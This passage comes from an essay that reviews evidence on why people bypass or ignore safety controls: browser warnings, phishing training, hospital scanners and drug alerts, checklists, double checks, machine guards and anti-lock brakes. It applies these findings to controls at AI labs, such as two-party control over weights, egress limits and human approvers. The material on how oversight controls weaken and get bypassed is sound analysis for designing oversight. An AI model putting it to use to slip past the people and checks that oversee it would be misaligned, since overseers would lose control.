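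Someone who dismisses all 509 warnings without reading them will be right 98% of the time but will miss all nine dangers that the detector found. Checking every warning for a minute would take eight and a half hours. Dismissing them is understandable when most of the warnings a person has seen were wrong. Changing how the warnings look might make people read them again, but would not make them more accurate. Hospitals have the same problem with drug alerts, as do software developers with the approval prompts of coding agents.

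The browser data only partly fit this arithmetic. As expected, people dismissed the more reliable malware and phishing warnings less often than SSL warnings. But Firefox and Chrome users faced many of the same faulty sites, and Chrome's redesign raised adherence by 25 percentage points without making the warnings more accurate. False alarms weaken a warning, but its design affects how much.

### Phishing lessons

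Many employers try to make people more careful before they face a danger. In *embedded phishing training*, the employer sends fake phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link gets a short lesson immediately. Dawkins and Haney call the training's effectiveness "a hotly-debated topic" in *Beyond the Click*.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested phishing training in a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, people who clicked got a lesson. Each group's lesson was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or specific to the email that had fooled them.

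Training reduced the click rate by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about a change in vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. The health system also required general security training every year, and people who had completed it recently clicked about as often as those who had completed it many months earlier.

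The effect was small partly because few people read the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of fatigue but found none, since people completed repeat lessons about as often as first ones. The design also limits the program's reach, because employees who don't click get no lesson that month. The trial therefore measured the value of a training program as employers run it, not how much a person would learn by studying the material.

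People who had finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking phishing links than people who had received one without finishing it. They may have been more careful to begin with, although finishing a static lesson was not associated with a similar reduction. Each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. The lessons may not have caused this increase, because only people who kept clicking could complete several of them, and statistical adjustment may not have removed that difference.

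Earlier trials were no more encouraging, according to Ho and colleagues' summary. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months and found that those who received training clicked more often than those who did not. A later, smaller study by Lain's group found that training helped slightly, but emails warning of consequences for future failures worked equally well. This suggests that much of any benefit comes from reminding people of the threat.

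Some studies report much better results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a program for more than 1,300 employees in which susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months. But that figure compares the same workforce at different times, and in San Diego the click rate could vary more than tenfold between emails. Unless an untrained group receives the same emails, a fall in clicks may only mean that the later emails were easier to recognize as phishing. The content of the lesson may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists an earlier trial in which 7.5% of people responded to a phishing message after mindfulness training, compared with 13.4% after additional training in rules for spotting one.

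These results are evidence against relying on reminders. But they are a weak test of the awareness claim where someone closed the lesson within seconds and the next attack came weeks later.

### Protections that need no decision

A mistake during the San Diego trial produced a rough comparison with an invisible control. The health system had to set its email filter to let the fake messages through. In each of two months, this exception failed for one group of untrained employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of their test messages. These employees had almost nothing to click on, whether they were careful or not. The comparison overstates the filter's effectiveness, because real attackers design their messages to get past it, and employees see only the phishing emails that do.

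Encryption by default works in a similar way. The browser and the website set up a private connection before the page loads, without asking the user anything. She notices the protection only when it fails. On some sites, the browser then shows a warning she can't click through, although she might try another browser. Akhawe and Felt found that these hard stops made up 20% of Chrome's SSL warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's.

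Encryption protects information on its way to a site, but a phishing site can also be encrypted and have a valid certificate. A user who thinks an encrypted site must be safe is making the same mistake as the office employees who assumed the company's defenses would catch any unsafe download.

When a trusted page loaded something from a dangerous site, such as an infected advertisement, Chrome replaced the whole page with a malware warning. Firefox blocked the dangerous part without a warning and showed the rest. Akhawe and Felt suggest that Chrome users sometimes disbelieved the warning because they trusted the site, which may be why the weekly click-through rate for malware warnings ranged from 11.2% to 24.9%.

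Silent blocking worked here because the list was accurate and Firefox could remove the danger without stopping the user's work. By contrast, if the detector in the invented example blocked every action it flagged, it would stop about 500 legitimate actions to prevent 9 dangerous ones, and the people affected would soon look for a way around it.

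## Hospital alerts, barcodes and checklists

Hospitals record drug errors, complications and deaths, so researchers there can study whether a control protects patients as well as whether staff obey it. Browser makers can count clicks, but they rarely learn whether the person who clicked came to harm. Most of the controls studied in hospitals are salient ones, such as scanners, pop-up alerts, checklists and second signatures.

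### Barcode scanners

A nurse giving a drug is often the last person who can catch a mistake. In hospitals with barcode scanners, she scans the drug's package and the patient's wristband, and a computer alerts her if either doesn't match the doctor's order. She can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. The share of US hospitals using these scanners rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

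*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon and colleagues, 2010) compared units with and without the scanners at an academic medical center that was introducing them. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses. Leaving aside doses given early or late, the error rate was 11.5% without scanners and 6.8% with them. The rate of errors that could have harmed a patient fell from 3.1% to 1.6%. The center did not assign scanners to units at random, so other changes during the rollout may explain part of the improvement.

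The new system also eliminated transcription errors. On units without it, staff made mistakes in 6.1% of the orders they transcribed. On units with it, researchers found no such mistakes, presumably because nobody had to copy the orders by hand. Nurses had little reason to work around this part of the system, because it saved them work.

But nurses found many ways around the scanners. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, and analyzed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. Nurses recorded 10.3% of doses without a confirming scan of the drug, and the figure for patient scans was 4.2%.

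The researchers identified 15 types of workaround. Some nurses made extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and stuck them on doorframes or carts, or wore them on their belts, so they could scan the copies without going to the bedside. Others scanned one package several times when a dose came in several packages. If the computer cart was too big for the room, a nurse might leave it in the hallway and take only the scanner inside, where she couldn't see a wrong-patient alert. Some nurses muted the alarms to let patients sleep.

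None of these workarounds was malicious, and many had obvious causes. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries died, and the pharmacy sent tablets in a different size from the one ordered. Some barcodes were unreadable because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered them. Koppel and colleagues linked every type of workaround to both the technology and how the hospital organized its work, so telling nurses to follow the rules would have left most of the causes in place. They concluded that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it.

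The override records did not help much in finding these causes. For about 24,600 of the 31,800 drug overrides, the only reason given was that the barcode would not scan, which could mean a fault in the barcode, the scanner or something else. Like the office worker who always justified new software in the same words, staff gave an explanation that was enough to proceed but did not help anyone understand the problem.

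### How a bypassed control can still work

Scanners can reduce errors even if nurses often bypass them. At the error rates that Poon and colleagues measured, 115 of every 1,000 doses would contain an error without scanners, compared with 68 with them. Suppose nurses bypass the scanner for 100 of those doses, roughly the rate in the other study, and errors are spread evenly. The 900 scanned doses would then include about 103 of the 115 errors, and the scanner would need to stop only 47 of them, a little under half, to produce the whole improvement. Scanning the other 100 doses would stop about 5 more.

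Bypassing the scanner lets through more preventable errors if errors are concentrated in those 100 doses. That is plausible, because an unusual package or an emergency can make both a bypass and a mistake more likely. If 40 of the 115 errors were among the bypassed doses, the scanner must have stopped 47 of the other 75. At that rate, it would have stopped about 25 more errors if nurses had scanned every dose. The same 10% bypass rate can therefore let through 5 preventable errors or 25, depending on which doses nurses bypass.

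Koppel and colleagues found that scanners also gave some nurses a false sense of security. These nurses stopped reading the drug's label or the patient's wristband because they expected the scanner to catch any mistake. The awareness claim predicts this carelessness for invisible controls, but these nurses handled the scanner many times a day. Noticing a control may not be enough to keep people alert to the danger.

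The same hospitals also had evidence that the scanners helped. Over one year at four of the hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were about to do after 23,828 alerts, for example by switching to the right drug or patient. That is nearly four such alerts for every 1,000 times they gave a drug or identified a patient.

When the equipment works, scanning may cause little friction. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a UK hospital. Drug rounds did not appear to take longer on the ward with scanners, and nurses there checked patients' identities more often. Two wards are a small sample, but the result fits Koppel and colleagues' finding that many of the causes were breakdowns and awkward exceptions.

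### Drug alerts

Doctors in most modern hospitals order drugs on a computer, which can warn them about an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. They usually override these alerts. In the 23 studies covered by *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts about drug combinations in 2020, or 92%.

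*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports about 4.4 million medication alerts at two other Saudi hospitals. Doctors there saw more than three alerts for every drug they ordered for an inpatient. They overrode 95% of all alerts and gave no reason for more than a third of them.

Doctors are sometimes right to override an alert, because it may be wrong or irrelevant. In the review of 23 studies, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, but the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. As with browser warnings, false alarms can outnumber correct ones when real dangers are rare.

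A doctor can also override an alert and still act on it. At the hospital that Alanazi and colleagues studied, the most common reason doctors gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by that they would adjust the dose (27%). Choosing a reason from a menu doesn't prove that the doctor followed through. But *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that doctors may override an alert when prescribing and later stop one of the drugs or order a heart test. High override rates are therefore weak evidence of fatigue, a term that Ray and Wilson (2026) found poorly defined in this field.

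Alerts can improve prescribing despite frequent overrides. Almost all the studies reviewed in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported some benefit to prescribing, and most of the alerts were interruptive. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* reports that alerts about psychiatric drugs in one US hospital raised the share of prescriptions at the recommended daily dose from 19% to 29%. It is less clear whether patients end up healthier. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the effect of interaction alerts on patients as unproven.

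Doctors pay more attention to some alerts than to others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there is no sign that they gradually stopped paying attention. Nearly all the overrides were for patients who had taken such painkillers before. For the other patients, doctors accepted 912 of 949 alerts (96%). The alerts were rare and patient-specific, which probably helped.

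### Removing low-value alerts

Some hospitals have responded to high override rates by removing alerts. After its override rate passed 90%, Indiana University Health deleted more than 100 alert rules over eight months, according to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*. The health system's leaders thought the problem was urgent and did little analysis first.

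Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviewed its alerts more systematically. Volunteers assessed them in a game with points and prizes, and recommended changes to some. The center removed some alerts and limited others to fewer situations or fewer people. Changing a fifth of the rule-based alerts reduced weekly alerts by 71,227, or 15%, according to VUMC (2022).

The medical center described all of these as interruptive alerts, but that can't be right if the baseline in Physician's Weekly is correct. That baseline is 488,425 alerts a week before the program, of which only 42,982 were interruptive. At least 28,000 of the alerts that disappeared, or about 40%, must then have been non-interruptive. The relief for doctors may therefore have been much more or much less than 15%.

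Another hospital asked its doctors which alerts bothered them most. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports that one of the most disliked alerts warned of a lower reimbursement for prescriptions with more than seven drugs. Another only informed the doctor that a drug was powerful. The hospital removed both because they were not critical to patient safety. Alerts about billing use up the same patience as alerts about dangerous drug combinations, as the compliance budget model would predict.

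A fall in the number of alerts shows that a hospital is interrupting its doctors less, but not that they read the remaining alerts more carefully. To find out whether they do, the hospital would have to track how doctors respond to a set of important alerts that it leaves unchanged while it removes the others.

### A trial of a near hard stop

If doctors override most alerts, a hospital can make an important one harder to override. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomized trial of such an alert at two Philadelphia hospitals. Their group had published the trial in 2010.

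The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Under the existing policy, a pharmacist called any doctor who prescribed the two together, but some doctors kept prescribing both. The new alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

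Clinicians could get past the block by telephoning the pharmacist or by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used the second route only seven times. The researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop because of these exceptions.

In a trial that began in August 2006, researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to the new alert or to the existing telephone calls. The computer also recorded when clinicians in the telephone group would have triggered the alert, so the researchers could compare what the two groups did next. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes.

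| | New alert | Telephone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 57% | 13.5% |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the odds of reordering the drug were 88% lower with the new alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although a difference remained at the end. Even a near hard stop may therefore become less effective as people get used to it.

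The researchers also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the group with the new alert. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days. The patients' records did not show that the delays had caused an infection or a clot. But the university's review board, which oversees the ethics of research, considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early. The board had initially been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from half the clinicians was ethical.

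The alerts in that group involved 52 patients, so the four who had a delay or a missed treatment were about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed these harms. To compare the two, researchers would also have to review the records of patients who received both drugs and count cases of bleeding.

The trial counted an abandoned order as a desired response whether the order was dangerous or the patient urgently needed the drug, so its measure of success could not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it judged a hard stop only by how many researchers abandoned their requests.

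The trial also changed what happened when nobody followed up. Under the old policy, the order went ahead unless the pharmacist's call persuaded the doctor to change it. The new alert stopped the order unless the doctor called the pharmacist. A busy doctor who forgot to call could therefore leave a patient without treatment, whereas before the patient would have stayed on a risky drug combination.

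A quicker exception route might have prevented some of the delays. The route inside the alert window was quick but accepted only one reason, and designers cannot list every legitimate reason in advance. Another option would have been to keep the block and have a pharmacist call about any order still blocked after, say, an hour. The trial did not test this combination, but it would have protected patients whose doctors neither changed the order nor asked for an exception.

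### The surgical checklist

Operating rooms provide the best-known evidence for deliberate friction. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, and the team stops to go through it before anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. According to *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, the checklist was meant to improve communication within the team and make care more consistent. The pauses take time, and everyone on the team is supposed to notice them.

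Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals around the world and compared patients' outcomes before and after. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, according to the summary in *Surgical checklists*. Many hospitals adopted the checklist because of these results, and Britain and Canada made it mandatory.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) then did a much larger study of hospitals across Ontario, Canada, and found no clear gain from checklists. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study covered 109,341 patients before the hospitals adopted checklists and 106,360 after. A study of that size could miss a small improvement by chance, but it is very unlikely to have missed a fall in deaths of nearly half.

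One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* notes that teams in earlier studies used the checklist incompletely even when they knew about it. The most common obstacle was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors. Even if a mandate gets the form completed, it can't make skeptical surgeons pay attention to the checks.

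Teams that tick the boxes without doing the checks could explain most of the difference. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when a team uses it properly, but only one team in five does, and the others gain nothing. Deaths across all hospitals would then fall by about 9%, which is far harder to detect. However, supporters of the checklist could use this explanation to dismiss any disappointing result. To test it, observers would have to record how each team used the checklist, without knowing how the patients fared, and then compare outcomes.

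The hospitals may also have differed in how much they could improve. Those in the first study were very diverse, and some may have lacked basic routines already common in Ontario. Teams that volunteer for a study may try harder than teams under orders. Because the first study compared patients before and after the checklist's introduction, other improvements at the same time could have made the checklist look more effective than it was.

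Other studies do not settle the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopedic patients in which staff received a training video and group sessions. Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, differences that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. An American study of 6,935 patients combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate barely changed, from 0.9% to 1%. Infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but this was the only clear change among nine comparisons. Even if nothing had really changed, nine independent comparisons would have about a 37% chance of producing at least one such result.

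The checklist probably helps some teams, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that making people pause makes them safer. If the benefit comes from what team members tell each other, a pause in which nobody says anything useful only slows the work.

### A second nurse's check

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. Koppel and colleagues saw second nurses confirm drugs without reviewing them. Two-party control over model weights resembles this rule and can fail in the same way.

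*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) measured how often the double-checking rule works. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and recorded how they carried out each check. In an *independent* check, the second nurse reaches a conclusion without help from the first. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose she has calculated.

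The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of them and an independent check for only 1.0%. The check was incomplete or missing for the remaining 6.5%. An audit that counted only completed checks would have shown 93.5% compliance.

Errors were not clearly less common or less serious for doses that required a check. A modest benefit remains possible, because the results are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher odds. Checks took 6.4 minutes on average, so the primed checks alone used about 350 hours of nursing time. There were only 36 independent checks, too few for the researchers to tell whether independent checks worked better.

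For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check, and they did so about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the checked doses than for the unchecked ones. Nurses who ask for a check may be more careful anyway, so the check itself may not explain the whole difference. But nurses may also pay more attention to a check they have chosen, and they can save it for doses they are unsure about.

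*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a later trial published in March 2026, tested 82 nurses from two children's hospitals in two-hour simulations with deliberate errors in the drugs. The nurses worked both alone and in pairs whose members checked independently, with the order randomized.

| Share of errors caught | One nurse | Two nurses checking independently |
|---|---|---|
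| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Independent checks helped overall, but only experienced nurses benefited. The small decline among less experienced nurses could be due to chance. Checking independently also took about five minutes longer per set of drugs.

Two nurses caught fewer errors than they would have if their misses were unrelated. One nurse missed 33.7% of errors, so two nurses with unrelated misses would both miss about 11% (0.337²) and catch 89%. They actually caught 77.7%. Some errors are probably hard for everyone to see, so the second nurse tends to miss the same ones as the first.

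The trial also found evidence of *social loafing*, in which people do less when they share a task. The less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when they worked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. A lab that adds a second approver could therefore weaken the first one's review, particularly if the first is new to the job.

Errors may be even harder to catch in real emergencies. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes practice resuscitations in which 29 drug errors could still be corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong without noticing the mistake.

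## Factory guards, car brakes and baggage screening

A machine operator can see the spinning tool that might take off a finger, whereas a nurse can't tell that a dose is wrong by looking at the syringe. If noticing a danger keeps people careful, we would expect few machine operators to disable safety equipment.

### Defeated machine guards

German workplace accident insurers kept finding in their investigations that someone had deliberately disabled a machine's guard or other safety device. To find out how often this happened and why, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, surveyed 940 people, about two thirds of them insurance inspectors or company safety specialists. Respondents estimated, on average, that 14% of safety devices were permanently disabled and another 23% temporarily, or 37% in all.

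Nobody counted the devices, and the estimates varied widely. Company safety specialists put the total at 32%, and inspectors put it at 38%. Sales of switch parts gave the estimates some indirect support. Many machine doors have a two-part safety switch. Closing the door pushes a metal tongue into a slot, which allows the machine to run. An operator can run the machine with the door open by plugging a spare tongue into the slot. Manufacturers admitted privately that they sold far more tongues than switches.

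Inspectors also filled in a longer questionnaire about each of 202 machines with a defeated device. Defeating the device took 12 minutes on average, and in about three quarters of cases it required no special tool or key. Operators could quickly undo 90% of the defeats, for example before an inspection. But when they disabled a device for a special task, they usually left it disabled after the machine returned to automatic operation.

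Most of the reasons were practical. In the larger survey, 43% of the explanations concerned saving time, working under time pressure or producing more. On the machines the inspectors examined, the devices often blocked the operator's view of the work or slowed the work down. Of the 100 machines with devices defeated for automatic operation, 60 had no safe way to make the manual adjustments the job required. At a company that makes foundry tools, operators sometimes defeated the doors of milling machines while setting them up. Other milling machines there had low-speed modes that let operators do the setup without disabling anything.

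In 19 of the 202 cases, the manufacturer's own technicians had shown operators how to defeat the device, and in 10 the machine came with the means to do it. DGUV, the umbrella organization of the German accident insurers, later published a survey of 839 people, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. Respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards in companies where managers tolerated the practice, compared with 22.9% in companies where they did not.

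The same survey asked which types of safeguard people defeated most.

| Type of safeguard | Respondents who said people defeated it frequently or permanently |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as doors with safety switches | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers | 14.9% |

A light barrier stops the machine when someone reaches through a beam. Until then, the operator has a clear view and nothing to open or close, so the control is nearly invisible in ordinary work. The earlier study found the same pattern, with light barriers and light curtains accounting for only 5 of the 279 defeated devices that inspectors recorded, compared with 117 for mechanical door switches.

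These figures favor invisible controls, but less strongly than they appear to. Neither survey established how many machines had each type of device, so a type may have few defeats only because it is rare. DGUV's third category also includes two-hand controls, which an operator notices every time she starts the machine. Apfeld and colleagues point out that devices without moving parts are usually hard to defeat with simple means, so operators may have wanted to disable them and failed. A safety-switch manufacturer commented in the same report that trying to build a switch nobody could defeat was a hopeless race against operators' creativity, and that the machine had to let people do their work.

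A light barrier also can't replace every guard, because it won't stop a piece of metal that flies out of the machine. Similarly, if an AI lab replaced two-party control with a background check, the check might do less to stop a thief.

The evidence from this setting goes against the awareness claim. Inspectors and safety specialists rated the danger from the defeated devices at 4.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while operators rated it at 2.53. Only 7% of operators said they felt unsafe at the machine, although 27 accidents and 13 near accidents had occurred on the 202 machines, not all of them because of the defeated device. Apfeld and colleagues explain that someone who breaks a rule a thousand times without harm comes to believe that harm never happens.

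Some of this gap may reflect what inspectors thought of operators, because inspectors could answer for operators who weren't available, and only about 31% of the questionnaires were completed on site. Operators who thought the machine dangerous may also have left its guard alone, which would have kept them out of the sample. Still, seeing a moving blade every day evidently did not keep everyone afraid of it. About 5% of the operators did not know that the device on their own machine was out of action.

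### Risk compensation

Drivers can cancel out a safety measure without disabling it, by driving faster. This is an example of *risk compensation*, the tendency of people who feel protected to take more risk. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in his 1975 paper *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. American rules introduced in the 1960s required seat belts and other equipment that made crashes easier to survive. Peltzman reasoned that drivers weigh the benefits of driving fast against the risk of injury, so they drive faster when a crash is less likely to hurt them.

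Peltzman compared road deaths after the rules with a forecast based on earlier years and concluded that the rules had not reduced the total. Fewer car occupants died than forecast, but more pedestrians did. Critics replied that the result depended heavily on the forecast, and that small changes in its assumptions could lead to the conclusion that the rules had saved many lives. Motor Authority's *Airbag and ABS safety in the spotlight again* reports that Purdue University researchers later studied accidents in Washington State and concluded that more aggressive driving had offset the benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes.

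Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so she can still steer. They allow a better test than national death rates because a company can put them in some of its cars but not others. In Munich, researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the hypothesis as the strict version of risk compensation, in which less cautious driving cancels the entire benefit. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

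According to Evans's summary in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the others. But the two groups had different kinds of crashes, and those the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced total harm.

The lack of a benefit also doesn't prove that drivers became careless. Evans, who worked for General Motors, compared the 1991 versions of seven of the company's models, which had no anti-lock brakes, with the 1992 versions, which had them as standard. On wet roads in five US states, the brakes were associated with a 32% lower risk of running into the car in front, but a 30% higher risk of being hit from behind. A car that stops sooner leaves the driver behind less room to stop, which could explain the increase even if people drove no differently.

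Researchers who watched drivers directly found mixed evidence of compensation. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio with a laser and checked their license plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Cars with anti-lock brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In Norway, researchers filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely but were no faster. Dense traffic may have kept everyone's speed down.

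In his 2000 review *Risky Business*, James Hedlund concluded that people compensate for some safety measures and not others, and that they rarely cancel the whole benefit. He thought compensation was more likely when people notice the measure, are affected by it, stand to gain from changing their behavior, and are free to change it.

### Protection that drivers do not notice

If Hedlund is right that people compensate less for safety measures they don't notice, invisible controls have an advantage that the awareness claim leaves out. A researcher who doesn't know about an egress limit can't become careless because of it. The idea is plausible, but the driving studies support it only indirectly.

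In the Oslo study, drivers seemed to compensate more for anti-lock brakes than for airbags. A driver can feel anti-lock brakes working, whereas an airbag does nothing until she crashes. However, the researchers had predicted the difference for another reason: anti-lock brakes help prevent accidents, while airbags only reduce injuries. Better brakes give a driver some reason to follow the car in front more closely, but an airbag gives her very little.

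Whether people know about a protection could also matter. In a US telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues summarize, many drivers did not know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them. This may help explain why speeds in Ohio barely differed. By contrast, on a closed track, people who had been told how the brakes worked and had practiced with them drove faster and braked later than a comparison group. But the comparison group had ordinary brakes and no explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from knowing about the protection.

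Drivers who knew less about their anti-lock brakes also seemed to benefit less from them. Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, analyzed about 21,000 replies from British car owners. After adjusting for mileage, age and other factors, they found that drivers with anti-lock brakes had about 3% fewer accidents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those drivers, people who knew more about the brakes reported fewer accidents. Among men up to the age of 55, only those who knew something about the brakes appeared to benefit.

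The likely reason is that anti-lock brakes depend on the driver, who has to press hard, keep pressing when the pedal shudders, and steer. A network block works whether or not a researcher understands it, so hiding it does less harm, at least until it fails or the researcher has to decide whether to trust it. None of these studies gave two groups the same protection and told only one group about it.

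### When a reliable system stops getting checked

Risk compensation concerns how people behave under protection. *Automation complacency* is a different problem, which can arise when their job is to monitor the protection itself. People monitoring an automatic system miss failures that they would have caught doing the task by hand. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010).

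In a typical experiment, a participant in a simulated cockpit keeps a marker on target and manages the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges and corrects faults. The system occasionally misses a fault, which the participant is supposed to notice. Participants whose system had constant reliability missed many more of its failures than those whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants caught most of the failures.

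Parasuraman and Manzey therefore treat complacency largely as a matter of how people divide their attention. Someone with three tasks gains little by checking the one that an automated system nearly always handles correctly, so she watches the other two. This is usually sensible, but it turns out badly in the rare case that the system fails, and the more reliable the system is, the less often she will have checked it.

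The review found complacency in both beginners and experts, including pilots, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It reached a similar conclusion about *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other available information contradicts it. Instructing people to double-check the advice did not prevent these errors, and adding a second person to the team did not reliably prevent them.

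Training did help when it included failures. In one line of experiments, participants who had seen the system give wrong advice during training later checked it more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could be wrong. But they still didn't check everything, and some followed wrong advice after looking at the information that should have warned them, since people can look at information without taking it in. Training also doesn't change people's reason for looking elsewhere, because the system works almost perfectly once they start the real job.

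Much of this research used laboratory experiments in which failures were far more frequent than in a cockpit or a well-run AI lab, so people monitoring real systems would have even less reason to check them. The findings suggest that showing a background control on a dashboard will achieve little if the person responsible for the dashboard has other work to do.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

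Airport screeners' main task is to look, with no automatic system to rely on, yet they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this effect with volunteers, who searched cluttered pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects for a tool, much as a screener searches an X-ray image for a weapon.

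| Share of pictures that contained a tool | Share of tools that volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The tools were no harder to see in the last condition. Volunteers who had learned that a picture almost certainly contained no tool gave up searching sooner. They also missed some tools because they pressed the "nothing there" button out of habit, then realized their mistake a moment later. In later experiments, letting people correct themselves reduced the misses in some tasks, but much of the effect remained in searches resembling baggage screening, and newly trained American airport screeners showed the same effect.

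Rarity therefore makes people worse at recognizing the few dangers that reach them, as well as filling a detector's warnings with false alarms. An approver who refuses one request in a thousand may well examine requests less carefully than one who refuses one in ten, even if both are equally conscientious.

### Inserting false threats

Airports respond by making screeners see threats more often. In *threat image projection*, software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat. If the threat was artificial, a message appears to identify it as such, and she clears the bag. If she misses an artificial threat, the system alerts her and records the miss.

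Measuring screeners' skill may be as valuable as giving them practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a screener examines 1,000 bags a day and that one bag in 10 million contains a real bomb. She would see one on average every 10,000 working days, or about 45 years, which is too rarely to measure her skill. If the software inserts a fake threat into the image of one bag in 50, she sees 20 a day and 400 in a month of 20 working days. Catching 340 of them would give her a detection rate of 85%, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

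The same method can show how often reviewers approve requests without examining them, which ordinary logs can't. If reviewers who examine a request catch 95% of planted dangers, and those who don't examine it catch none, then a team that catches 76% is examining about 80% of its requests (0.76 ÷ 0.95).

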